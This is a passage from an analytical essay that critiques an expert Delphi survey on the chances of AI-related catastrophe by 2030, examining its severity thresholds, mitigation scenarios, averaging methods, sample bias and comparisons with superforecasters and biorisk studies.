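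The drone comment is the most useful in this respect because it ties a casualty count, which other panellists could check, to a level on the scale. For a future catastrophe, a panellist could do something similar by estimating separately how many groups would attempt an attack, how much AI would improve their chances, and how often defences would fail. The others could then see which step they disagreed about. The survey asked panellists for reasons but did not ask them to break their estimates down this way.

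### A million deaths and 100 billion dollars

Two panellists who gave identical answers may have had very different catastrophes in mind, because the scale puts more than a million deaths on the same level as a loss of $100 billion. One way to compare these harms is to use the monetary value that governments put on preventing a death when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost.

These sums are called the "value of a statistical life". The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to reduce their risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. The group can then expect one fewer death, for which it is willing to pay $10 million in total. The EPA stresses that this is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

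The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for analyses based on 2025 prices. The US health department's central estimate is almost the same, at $14.1 million, according to Kearsley (2026), in *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*. Using the transport figure:

- 1,000,000 deaths × $14.2 million = $14.2 trillion
- $100 billion ÷ $14.2 million = about 7,000 deaths

By this measure, the threshold for deaths is 142 times as high as the threshold for financial loss. A disaster that killed 7,000 people would be about as bad as a $100 billion loss, but it would rate as severe on the scale, while the loss would rate as catastrophic.

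The two columns match better at lower levels of harm. A hundred deaths are equivalent to $1.4 billion, and both figures fall in the severe category. Above about 700 deaths, the equivalent sum exceeds $10 billion and the two figures fall in different categories.

The official figure is based on what Americans are willing to pay for small reductions in risk, and analysts usually apply lower values in poorer countries. It also leaves out the additional damage when a million people die at once, such as the collapse of hospitals and governments. Counting that damage would make the gap larger. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact value, because the thresholds would be equal only if a life were worth $100,000, less than a hundredth of the official figure.

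The thresholds for intangible harms are even harder to compare. Saeri and colleagues suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They accept that the examples at each level may not be equivalent and say that agreeing on better ones would take a separate Delphi study.

Panellists were to use the highest level reached in any area, so the easiest threshold to pass has the most influence on the answer. For dangerous capabilities, that is probably the financial threshold, since a cyberattack could do $100 billion of damage without killing many people. A government would therefore learn little from the 21.5% about the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic. The figure would be more useful to an insurer, because either a cyberattack or a pandemic might bankrupt it.

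The mismatch may also affect the ranking, because a risk that mainly threatens lives has to do far more damage to count as catastrophic than one that mainly threatens the economy. Two risks with the same chance of catastrophe can therefore differ greatly in the harm they could do.

### Discussion and test questions

Other methods of asking experts would have dealt with some of these problems. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) also has experts answer privately, see the group's answers and then answer again. The main difference is that they have a facilitated discussion before answering again, in which they find out whether they understood the question the same way. They also give the lowest and highest plausible values and a best guess for each probability, which records how uncertain they are about it.

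A discussion of this kind would probably have exposed the ambiguities in the Delphi question. The panellist who asked about absolute harm could have got an answer, and everybody could then have used the same baseline. But IDEA works best with small groups. Facilitated discussions of 24 subjects among 272 people in 37 countries would have been very hard to arrange, and confident speakers can influence a discussion too much. The Delphi study was less clear than it could have been, but it had breadth and anonymity.

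Analysts can also give some experts more weight than others. In a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts first answer test questions whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. Experts get more weight if their stated uncertainty matches the facts and they are reasonably precise. Suppose three experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 5%, 20% and 60%. A simple average, as used in the Delphi study, gives 28%. Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, based on their test results, would give 15%, while the same weights in reverse order would give 42.5%.

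Experts' answers about dangerous capabilities differ so widely that the choice of how much weight each expert gets could change the result more than adding another hundred panellists would. Suitable test questions for setting those weights are hard to find. Analysts could ask how many hospitals will report ransomware attacks next quarter, or how a new model will score on a cyber benchmark, and check the answers within months. But someone who forecasts ransomware well might have no special insight into a kind of disaster that has never happened.

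## What an estimate with mitigations means

The Delphi panellists estimated each risk twice, once for business as usual and once on the assumption that people make some effort to reduce it. For dangerous capabilities, their average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 fell from 21.5% to 12%. Nobody told the panellists what the precautions were or asked how well particular ones would work, so the survey can't show that sensible precautions would prevent almost half of the danger.

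### Supposing that people act

The 12% is a conditional probability, which is the chance of one thing supposing that another is true. A panellist could give this answer while believing that governments and companies will do nothing. Turning it into a forecast would also require the chance that they act. If that chance were 40%, and business as usual were the only alternative, the overall chance of catastrophe would be

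0.4 × 12% + 0.6 × 21.5% = 17.7%

The panellists did not estimate how likely either scenario was, and the two scenarios do not cover every possible future. Governments could respond to a disaster with measures far more drastic than pragmatic ones, and companies could drop safeguards they already have. Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause in February 2026, and New York removed the ban on release from its RAISE Act before the law took effect. Panellists who expected more changes like these had no scenario that matched their view.

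Even the gap between the two estimates may not be the effect of the measures, because the survey's wording allows two readings. A panellist could imagine adding the measures to the world of 2025, or could imagine a world in which governments had chosen to adopt them. Governments might act against AI risks only after a frightening incident, so a world with mitigations may also be one where AI has turned out to be more dangerous than people thought. A panellist who reasoned this way would give a higher figure than one who used the first reading. Similarly, towns with flood walls may flood more often than towns without them, even though the walls reduce flooding, because people build them beside dangerous rivers.

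### One sentence for each scenario

MIT FutureTech published definitions of the two scenarios with the results. Under business as usual, governments and organisations keep to their existing practices and "do not implement additional AI-specific risk mitigations". Under pragmatic mitigations, they "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". The definitions include no further detail.

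Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description brief. They worried that a more specific version, such as one that specified spending as a percentage of GDP, would anchor panellists on a number that even experts could not interpret in practical terms. A detailed package of policies would also have included political assumptions that panellists might reject. But with no description at all, some panellists might have assumed the best possible response and others the worst. The people who tested the survey took "pragmatic mitigations" to mean realistic near-term measures, as the team intended.

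These concerns are reasonable, but Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the brevity may have led different experts to imagine different policies, which adds noise to any comparison of the scenarios.

The baseline is vague too. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the press release for the study, describes it as "current trajectories without mitigation". This is misleading because the leading developers already had safety frameworks, filters and security controls in September 2025, and under business as usual they would keep them. A law like California's SB 53 is harder to classify. One panellist might include it in business as usual because it was already law when the survey ended, while another might count it as an additional mitigation because it did not take effect until January 2026.

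One panellist, commenting on overreliance on AI, objected to the word "cost-effective", apparently reading it as "cheap", and pointed out that people don't cut costs on nuclear safety. To an economist, an expensive measure is cost-effective if it prevents enough harm. The US transport department's valuation puts a million deaths at $14.2 trillion, so reducing the chance of a disaster that large by one percentage point would be worth about $142 billion. Someone using the economist's meaning could include very costly measures in the scenario that someone thinking of cheap ones would leave out.

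### From 18 risks to five

With pragmatic mitigations, the number of risks with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12%. Power centralisation was at 11%, as was inequality and unemployment. All 24 risks stayed at 5% or more.

The table shows six risks with both figures available. The business-as-usual figure for environmental harm comes from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*. The one for misalignment is approximate because Saeri and colleagues' text gives only the size of the fall and the end point.

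| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigations | Fall in points | Proportional cut | Fall if every risk were cut by 44% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 9.5 | 44% | 9.5 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9.0 | 43% | 9.2 |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 7.0 | 39% | 7.9 |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 5 | 29% | 7.5 |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% | 8 | 47% | 7.5 |
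| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 9.6 | 58% | 7.3 |

Saeri and colleagues observe that the largest falls were for risks with a relatively high chance of catastrophe under business as usual. This would happen even if mitigations cut every risk by the same proportion. A 44% cut takes 8.8 percentage points off a 20% risk but only 4.4 off a 10% risk. A large fall in percentage points is therefore poor evidence that a risk is easy to reduce.

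The proportional cuts are more informative because they account for how high each probability started. The 44% cut for dangerous capabilities is unremarkable, close to those for weapons and cyberattacks and for misalignment. The probability for competitive dynamics fell by about the same number of percentage points, but that was a 58% cut. The cut for environmental harm was only 29%.

Those differences might reflect what the panellists thought people could achieve. One argued that industry could very easily reduce racing between developers, for example by forming a jointly owned insurance company that polices its members. Another expected data centres and large models to keep using energy and straining resources. But only 68 panellists claimed expertise in competitive dynamics and 34 in environmental harm, so a few people with strong views could have moved either average a long way.

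### Three explanations that the survey can't separate

Saeri and colleagues give three possible explanations for the larger falls. Experts may think that pragmatic measures work better against those risks, measures against them may already be under way, or the falls may be larger partly because those estimates started higher and had more room to fall. They say their design can't distinguish between these explanations.

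Each panellist gave one distribution of points for each risk in each scenario. The answers don't show which measures the panellist had in mind, how much each would help, or whether any had already begun, so almost any pattern of falls would fit some mixture of the three explanations.

The idea that measures were already under way also fits the scenarios poorly. A precaution that developers are already taking is part of their existing practices, so it should lower the estimate for business as usual. It can widen the gap between the scenarios only if panellists left it out of the first estimate and counted it in the second, or expected developers to extend it. The scenarios were loosely worded, so some panellists probably did, but the published results don't show how many.

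One panellist raised a fourth possibility. They noticed that their own estimates for overreliance had shifted by about five percentage points between the scenarios, and wondered how much of that was a bias towards round numbers. Anyone who rates a risk and then has to rate it again "with mitigations" will feel that the second number ought to be lower, and taking off five or ten points is an easy way to lower it.

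The severity scores fit this suspicion fairly well. Mean severity fell for all 24 risks, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale. The same vague effort would be unlikely to help almost equally against deepfakes, bioweapons, job losses and carbon emissions. Statistical tests comparing each panellist's two answers found a significant fall for every risk, but a habit among panellists of subtracting a little would produce that result too.

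The study's website makes the gap between the two estimates look more meaningful than it is. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* includes a ranking of the risks by how much mitigations reduce their mean severity, so small differences between similar reductions determine a risk's place. MIT says the lines between the two estimates on another chart illustrate "how interventions could shift risk levels". Saeri and colleagues are more careful in the paper, where they say they did not ask which mitigations would work, which people should adopt, or how tractable each risk is.

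### What the panellists had in mind

Some of the printed comments mention particular measures, and these show how widely the panellists' assumptions differed. The printed comments are too small a selection to show how common each view was.

One panellist's detailed list of mitigations for dangerous capabilities included mandatory testing before release, incident reporting, capability thresholds, and compute governance, which means controls on the chips and data centres that developers need to train large models. Developers would also have to let testers attack a model before deploying it. The panellist thought these steps would make the worst outcomes less likely but leave considerable risk, because models would keep spreading and companies would still have reasons to build them into their products.

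A panellist who commented on weapons and cyberattacks took almost the opposite view, that the pragmatic mitigation is for all sides to have the capability, so that attackers and defenders reach a sort of equilibrium. Both answers contribute to averages of 12%, but a government that tried to follow both would have to restrict the most capable models while also distributing them.

The measures panellists assumed varied in strength as well as kind. For misalignment, one panellist expected much of the reduction in risk to come from slowing AI progress and forcing labs to adopt basic internal security. For loss of human agency, another assumed labels showing where content came from, takedowns, and screens that offer users a choice. With these measures, the panellist lowered the estimated chance of catastrophe from 10% to 5%. For power centralisation, a panellist assumed that pragmatic measures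 would target safety, not competition.

Two panellists could therefore agree about the effect of every policy and still give very different answers. Suppose both put the risk from dangerous capabilities at 20% without mitigations, and think that testing before release would cut it to 16% and that also slowing AI progress would cut it to 8%. The one who takes "pragmatic" to mean testing alone will answer 16%, and the one who includes the slowdown will answer 8%. The average of their answers is 12%, but neither thinks the risk would be 12% with testing alone or with both measures.

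The panellists' reasons for expecting harm to continue are easier to compare. The panellist who wanted all sides to have the capability still expected cyberattacks to cause catastrophic losses, because AI agents would find kinds of attack that defenders don't know exist. This panellist compared such attacks to earthquakes, which people can't prevent but can prepare for and rebuild after. Another, writing about the security of AI systems, thought that better isolation and practice at handling incidents would make disasters rarer, but that substantial incidents would stay common because AI use keeps growing.

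Some obstacles are outside any one developer's control. MIT points out that if one country regulates AI with dangerous capabilities, the world might still be at risk from countries that don't. Testing a model before release would also do little to prevent power centralisation. A panellist argued that the companies developing AI are often in the best position to capture its benefits, so their advantage reinforces itself.

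### A study that named its safeguards

Forecasters can be much more specific when they study one danger instead of 24. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, how likely a human-caused epidemic was to kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. Participants then answered again, assuming that large language models (LLMs) had reached various levels of ability and that certain safeguards were in place.

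The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives these results for the median expert.

| What the experts had to suppose | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
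| AI enables half of non-experts to make the virus, and the safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, developers of frontier models would have to keep the weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. Major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic nucleic acids (DNA and RNA made to order) to screen their customers and look for suspicious orders.

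In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the safeguards reduce the estimated risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. The abstract mentions the 0.4% after a rise to 1.5%, so a reader could easily think that the reduction was from 1.5%. Under the supposition behind the 1.25%, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the baseline and the safeguards remove 0.85, or about 89% of what AI added. The experts also expected the safeguards to bring the risk close to the baseline if AI enabled only 10% of non-experts to make the virus.

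This is far more useful to a government than the Delphi result, because it links a reduction to measures officials could write into law. The experts also assumed the same level of AI capability with and without the safeguards. In the Delphi study, a panellist who thought of mitigations as slowing AI progress would have compared a more capable AI with a less capable one.

The biology experts' 89% is a share of the risk that AI adds, whereas the Delphi study's 44% is a share of the whole estimate. Measured the Delphi way, the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% is 68%. The biology experts were also considering a demanding package, including a ban on releasing the weights of frontier models, which many people would not call pragmatic. Their higher figure therefore doesn't mean that they were more optimistic about mitigation in general. They still had to guess how well the safeguards would work, since a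 legal duty to screen orders doesn't guarantee that every supplier will do it properly.

### When the supposition comes true

Naming a condition also lets people notice when it has been met. Most participants did not expect AI to match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. An expert who had put the risk at 0.3% in general, and at 1.5% if AI matched the virologists, should then have raised the general estimate to about 1.5%, other things being equal.

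A later survey suggests that forecasters did not make that move. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 people with a record of accurate forecasts, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how likely a similar event was in 2028. The survey took place after o3 had passed the test, and it used a slightly broader definition of the event that also counted damage of $1 trillion. The median answer was still 0.3%.

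The two groups were different, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent. But it is a reason for caution about conditional forecasts, however well the question specifies the condition. Before AI passed the test, experts may have imagined that a model this good would also have many other worrying abilities, whereas once it had passed, they could see that the world looked much the same.

Parry and colleagues then asked people to estimate the risk again after learning the result of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which access to AI did not significantly improve novices' success. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

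The forecasters also estimated the risk if a future trial with newer models had a different result. If 5% of participants completed the core tasks, their median estimate was 0.3%. If 25% of the AI group succeeded but only 5% of the internet group did, it was 0.7%, and if 50% of the AI group succeeded, it was 1.3%. These conditions are precise enough to check against a new trial.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely the conditions were. The median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030, so the forecasters considered 25% much higher than the likely result. There is no equivalent figure for whether organisations and governments will make pragmatic efforts.

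Modelling the steps between an ability and the harm is another way to make a condition precise. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* supposes that AI increases the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and helps them plan attacks. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing 12,000 by the increase of 0.85 percentage points shows that the model assumes an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Readers who think that is too high can change it and recalculate, which they can't do with a Delphi panellist's estimate of 12%.

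### What a better question would specify

A better question about mitigations would specify the measures, who has to take them, when they start and how well people comply. Recommendations from Harvard's Belfer Center give an idea of the detail required. Under them, the US would screen all orders of synthetic nucleic acids longer than 50 nucleotides (the units that make up DNA and RNA), including private-sector orders, and suppliers would have to verify their customers and report any who failed the checks.

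Researchers could ask experts to suppose that the US, the EU and China all enforce such a rule from January 2028, and that inspectors find 95% of suppliers complying. The experts would estimate how likely it is that someone uses AI to help cause an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people that year. They would then make the same estimate without the rule, assuming equally capable AI in both cases. They would also estimate how likely the rule is to pass.

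Doing this for 24 risks would exhaust the panel. An easier improvement would be to keep the vague scenario but ask panellists, once they had given their estimate, to tick the measures they had assumed. Showing the list only afterwards would avoid the anchoring that worried Saeri and colleagues. The answers would also show whether panellists had counted measures that were already under way, and whether those who assumed stronger measures expected a larger reduction.

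Researchers could also assign panellists at random to different named packages and compare the groups. That would prevent panellists from just subtracting five points from their previous answer, but it would need a large panel. If the 120 people who rated dangerous capabilities were split into two equal groups, and their answers varied as much as they seem to have done under business as usual, the margin of error on the difference would be almost 10 percentage points, as large as the whole fall from 21.5% to 12%. Asking each panellist about every package would give a more precise comparison, but panellists might again be tempted to subtract a round number. Saeri and colleagues propose a separate Delphi study in which experts would rate possible mitigations for effectiveness and tractability. A study devoted to mitigations would have room for questions this detailed.

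## How far the expert probabilities can be relied on

Some news reports have misread the experts' probabilities. According to the headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026), one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities. The Delphi panellists instead estimated the chance of catastrophic harm from such capabilities, and their estimates averaged 21.5%. They may all have thought that AI could develop the capabilities.

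### An average that few panellists may share

Very different panels can produce the same average. The table shows three imaginary panels of 120 people, the number who rated dangerous capabilities.

| Answers | Mean | Median | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All say 21.5% | 21.5% | 21.5% | No spread |
| 60 say 11.5%, 60 say 31.5% | 21.5% | 21.5% | 19.7% to 23.3% |
| 90 say 5%, 30 say 71% | 21.5% | 5% | 16.4% to 26.6% |

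The published interval of 16.9% to 26.4% is close to the interval for the panel split between 5% and 71%, so the real panellists must have disagreed about as much as that panel did.

With answers so far apart, the result depends heavily on how researchers combine them. On the split panel, the mean is 21.5% and the median is 5%. Some forecasting researchers prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 12%. (It is a coincidence that this matches the real panel's estimate with mitigations.)

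The argument for the mean is that if each person on the split panel is equally likely to be right, there is a one in four chance that the true figure is 71%, and the overall chance is 21.5%. The argument for the median is that a few people who exaggerate can't pull it upwards. A government deciding whether to prepare should probably use something closer to the mean, because ignoring a quarter of the specialists would be reckless. But it would be wrong to say that experts put the chance at about one in five, because nobody on the split panel gave an estimate near that.

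Saeri and colleagues suggest that past events explain some of the difference between risks. Panellists could base their cybercrime estimates partly on damage that has already happened, but they had no such record for dangerous capabilities, misalignment or power centralisation. The team has put its data on the Open Science Framework, a public archive, so anyone who prefers the median can calculate it.

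### The order of the top five

Experts gave dangerous capabilities the highest average probability of catastrophe, but that doesn't establish that this risk is the most dangerous of the 24. The next table shows its estimated lead over each of the other four risks at the top of the severity ranking. The margins of error are calculated from the published intervals, treating the people who rated each risk as separate groups.

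| Compared with | Lead in percentage points | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 0.5 | −7.3 to 8.3 |
| Power centralisation | 3.5 | −4.4 to 11.4 |
| Competitive dynamics | 4.9 | −1.8 to 11.6 |
| False information | 8.7 | 2.1 to 15.3 |

Only the lead over false information is clearly larger than zero. The published intervals for those two risks overlap slightly, but two averages can still differ reliably when that happens. For the other three risks, a different set of similar experts could easily have produced a different order.

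Some panellists rated more than one of these risks. If those who gave a high figure for one tended to do the same for another, the true ranges are narrower than those in the table. The public data would allow a better comparison that uses only people who rated both of the risks being compared.

Even a very narrow interval would account only for chance variation in who answered. If most panellists read the question in a way that raised their answers, or shared a mistaken belief about AI, surveying another thousand people like them would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

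### No single figure for AI as a whole

In a June 2026 news release from the University of Queensland (2026), Michael Noetel, one of the study's lead researchers, said that the experts judged the probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI over the next five years to be at least 10%. But the panel never estimated a probability for AI as a whole. The team used 10% as a threshold for individual risks, and 18 of the 24 met it. MIT Sloan cautions in its release against combining the figures into an overall one, because the categories overlap and the scenarios behind them may interact.

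The figures do set a lower limit on the chance of catastrophe from AI of any kind. If the chance from dangerous capabilities is 21.5%, the overall chance can't be lower. The university's "at least" is therefore correct, but the number is lower than it needs to be.

There is almost no useful upper limit. If catastrophes from the 24 risks were unrelated, with 18 of them at exactly 10% and the other six at 5%, the chance of at least one would be

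1 − (0.90^18 × 0.95^6) = 89%

Many of the actual figures are higher than that, so the result would be higher too. If the same few disasters account for most of the probability in every category, the overall chance might be only a little above 21.5%.

Many panellists would probably reject 89% as an estimate for AI as a whole. They could say they had counted the same disasters under several headings. Another explanation, which would cast more doubt on their answers, is that people tend to give higher probabilities when they consider the parts of a danger separately than when they consider the whole. Asking the same people about AI as a whole would have provided a useful check on the 24 separate answers.

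### Who chose to answer

The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, and people who think a danger is exaggerated rarely spend years working on it. Saeri and colleagues admit that experts who volunteered may be more worried than others, and that the panellists rated only their own fields, where their concern may have been greatest.

Only about a fifth of the experts whom the team invited directly or through colleagues took part. If these participants averaged 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and the other four fifths would have averaged 10%, the average for everyone invited would be 12.3%. Nobody knows what the others would have said, so the true correction could be larger, smaller or in the opposite direction.

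A response rate of 20% is not unusually low for this kind of research. AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, had a 15% response rate in 2023, according to its *FAQ*. But it invited people who had published at six venues, whether or not they worked on risk, so its results are more informative about AI researchers in general.

That survey has critics too. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts received money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. It also reports that some researchers suspected this money had influenced how AI Impacts framed questions about existential risk. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, said that some people in AI feel the focus on such risks comes at the expense of other issues. AI Impacts says its methods are much stronger than is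 typical, and contrasts them with those of another survey, which had a response rate of 4% and was less transparent about how it chose whom to ask.

A commercial bank paid for the Delphi study, so the objection about money has less force against it. The objection about framing is stronger here, because panellists read a scale that ended in global collapse and then had to divide 100 points among its levels. Giving the top level zero is a strong claim, so a panellist who had barely considered a catastrophe might still have given it five points.

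Some evidence also suggests that worry extends well beyond specialists. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This makes it harder to dismiss the Delphi panel as a small group of campaigners, but it does not support any particular probability, since a person could reasonably want a slowdown because of a 2% risk.

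### Experts and superforecasters

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Nobody knows how well calibrated the Delphi panellists are, because the team chose them for their knowledge of AI risk, not for a record of accurate predictions. Saeri and colleagues defend that choice by arguing that generalist forecasters lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. They accept that choosing specialists may make calibration worse, since specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters, who have exceptional records of predicting events, mostly in politics and economics.

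The best-known evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Experts and superforecasters made predictions, explained their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity, about 800 million people, within five years. The median expert on AI put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.01%.

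That is a 35-fold difference, but the two groups were much closer on less remote possibilities. For a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, for example, the experts said 20% and the superforecasters 9%. Simply dividing the Delphi panel's 21.5% by 35 would therefore be a mistake. The tournament also took place before the release of ChatGPT, and superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that resolve within a year or two. Their record is a reason to take their low estimates seriously, but it does not show that they can predict unprecedented disasters.

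### A million deaths and 800 million

The Delphi estimate is far above both figures from the tournament, but Saeri and colleagues point out that their panel used a much lower threshold for a disaster, a million deaths rather than 800 million.

Comparing the two would require guessing how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. A common assumption is that the chance of at least N deaths is proportional to N^(−a), where a higher value of a means that large disasters are rarer compared with small ones.

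| Assumption | Chance of 1 million deaths, from the experts' 0.35% | Chance of 1 million deaths, from the superforecasters' 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.25 | 1.9% | 0.05% |
| a = 0.5 | 9.9% | 0.28% |

If *a* is 0.5, the experts in the tournament no longer look very different from the Delphi panel, especially since the table covers only deaths and the panel also had to consider money, democracy and privacy. If *a* is 0.25, most of the gap remains. There is no record of AI disasters from which to estimate *a*.

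Saeri and colleagues also claim that their panel's judgements were broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms, "within an order of magnitude". This is a weak test, because an order of magnitude is a factor of ten. A panel estimate of 21.5% would count as consistent with any platform estimate above about 2%, but a government would prepare very differently for a 2% chance than for a 20% chance.

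A question on Metaculus, a website where people publish forecasts, is cited to support the claim. It is about AI causing 1,000 deaths or a loss of $200 billion, whereas the Delphi study's thresholds for a catastrophe are 1 million deaths or $100 billion. An AI-assisted poisoning that killed 5,000 people would therefore count only on Metaculus, and a cyberattack that cost $150 billion would count only in the Delphi study. Two groups could expect the same future and still give different probabilities, or give the same probability while expecting different disasters.

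A narrower forecast helps show what could make up the 21.5%. The biosecurity and biology experts surveyed by Williams, Righetti and colleagues gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. At that rate, the chance over five years would be about 1.5%. Either most of the Delphi panel's 21.5% came from other dangers, such as cyberattacks, or the panel thought such an epidemic was much more likely than these experts did.

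### Forecasts of AI progress

Superforecasters did worse than experts at predicting recent AI progress (Todd, 2026), so the tournament doesn't necessarily show that superforecasters are sober and experts alarmist. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and also makes forecasts, scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

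| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
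| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | None yet (most forecasters) | None yet |

These results weaken the case for preferring superforecasters on questions about AI. If superforecasters expected today's models to be much less capable, their estimates of the danger may be too low for the same reason. The results are weaker evidence than a count of successes and failures would imply, because most of the misses come from a single trend that moved faster than expected.

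However, faster AI progress does not necessarily mean more harm. Forecasters badly underestimated what AI would be able to do, but most were right that the economy would not yet look very different (last row of the table). Suppose a superforecaster gives a 20% chance that AI will have a certain dangerous capability by 2030, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it does, making the overall chance 1%. If the capability then arrives years early, the forecaster should raise the estimate to 5%, a large correction but still far below 21.5%. The chance that the capability leads to catastrophe depends on criminals, safeguards and luck, and a benchmark score is poor evidence about any of them.

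Expecting faster progress does not always make a forecaster more accurate, either. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI develops from ordinary software agents to superintelligence within a few years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. The scenario was closer than many forecasts, but it erred in the opposite direction by predicting progress that was too fast.

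Todd's evidence is therefore a good reason not to lower the Delphi figures by some fixed amount just because experts gave them, but it is not a reason to think the figures are right.

### What could be checked by 2030

The Delphi estimates cover only five years, so people will soon be able to compare them with events. Adding up the probabilities gives the expected number of risks that reach the catastrophic level, even if the catastrophes are related, but not the chance of at least one catastrophe. The panel put 18 risks at 10% or more and the other six at 5% or more, so the total is at least 2.1. If the panel is right on average, about two or more of the 24 categories should contain a catastrophe by late 2030, though a single disaster could count in more than one category.

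If no catastrophes occurred, the panel would look too pessimistic, but that would not prove its probabilities wrong. Under its probabilities, the chance of seeing no catastrophes would be at most 11% if the different kinds were unrelated. If they tended to happen together, that chance could be as high as 78.5%, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities.

The lower levels of harm offer a better test because they should produce more events. Panellists also estimated the chances of substantial and severe harm, and researchers could check those estimates against MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which, according to MIT Sloan, already links risks to more than 1,400 incidents. A panellist who was badly wrong about attacks costing $50 million would deserve less trust on attacks costing $100 billion, though good calibration on the smaller attacks would not guarantee accuracy on the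 larger ones.

Anyone checking the probabilities would first have to decide which harms AI caused. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Slattery's post, asked whether the figures reflect AI or dangers that already existed. This is probably the most important outside criticism of the study so far, because the survey has no answers about other sources of risk to compare the figures with. A repeat of the survey could ask about harm from all sources as well as harm from AI.

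AI systems could also provide a second set of forecasts at little expense. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers could put all 24 questions to several of these systems every month and track how the answers change. But the paper lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges, and the estimates with mitigations are conditional. A good record on elections is also weak evidence that a forecaster, human or AI, can predict catastrophes that have never happened.

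### Is 10% intolerable?

Saeri and colleagues write that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". They cite two documents for this claim, both about dams, one from the US Bureau of Reclamation and one from the US Army Corps of Engineers. In MIT Sloan's release, Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, compares AI with nuclear power and aviation, and TechTarget quotes an AI executive who says that regulators in those industries would respond immediately.

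Dam engineers work with yearly risks, so the five-year figures need converting. If the chance is the same every year, a five-year probability p corresponds to a yearly probability of 1 − (1 − p)^(1/5). The bureau has long held that the case for acting grows as the chance of failure rises above about 1 in 10,000 a year.

| Estimate | Over five years | Per year | Multiple of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
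| Dangerous capabilities, business as usual | 21.5% | 4.7% | About 470 |
| Dangerous capabilities, with mitigations | 12% | 2.5% | About 250 |
| The level used to count the 18 risks | 10% | 2.1% | About 210 |

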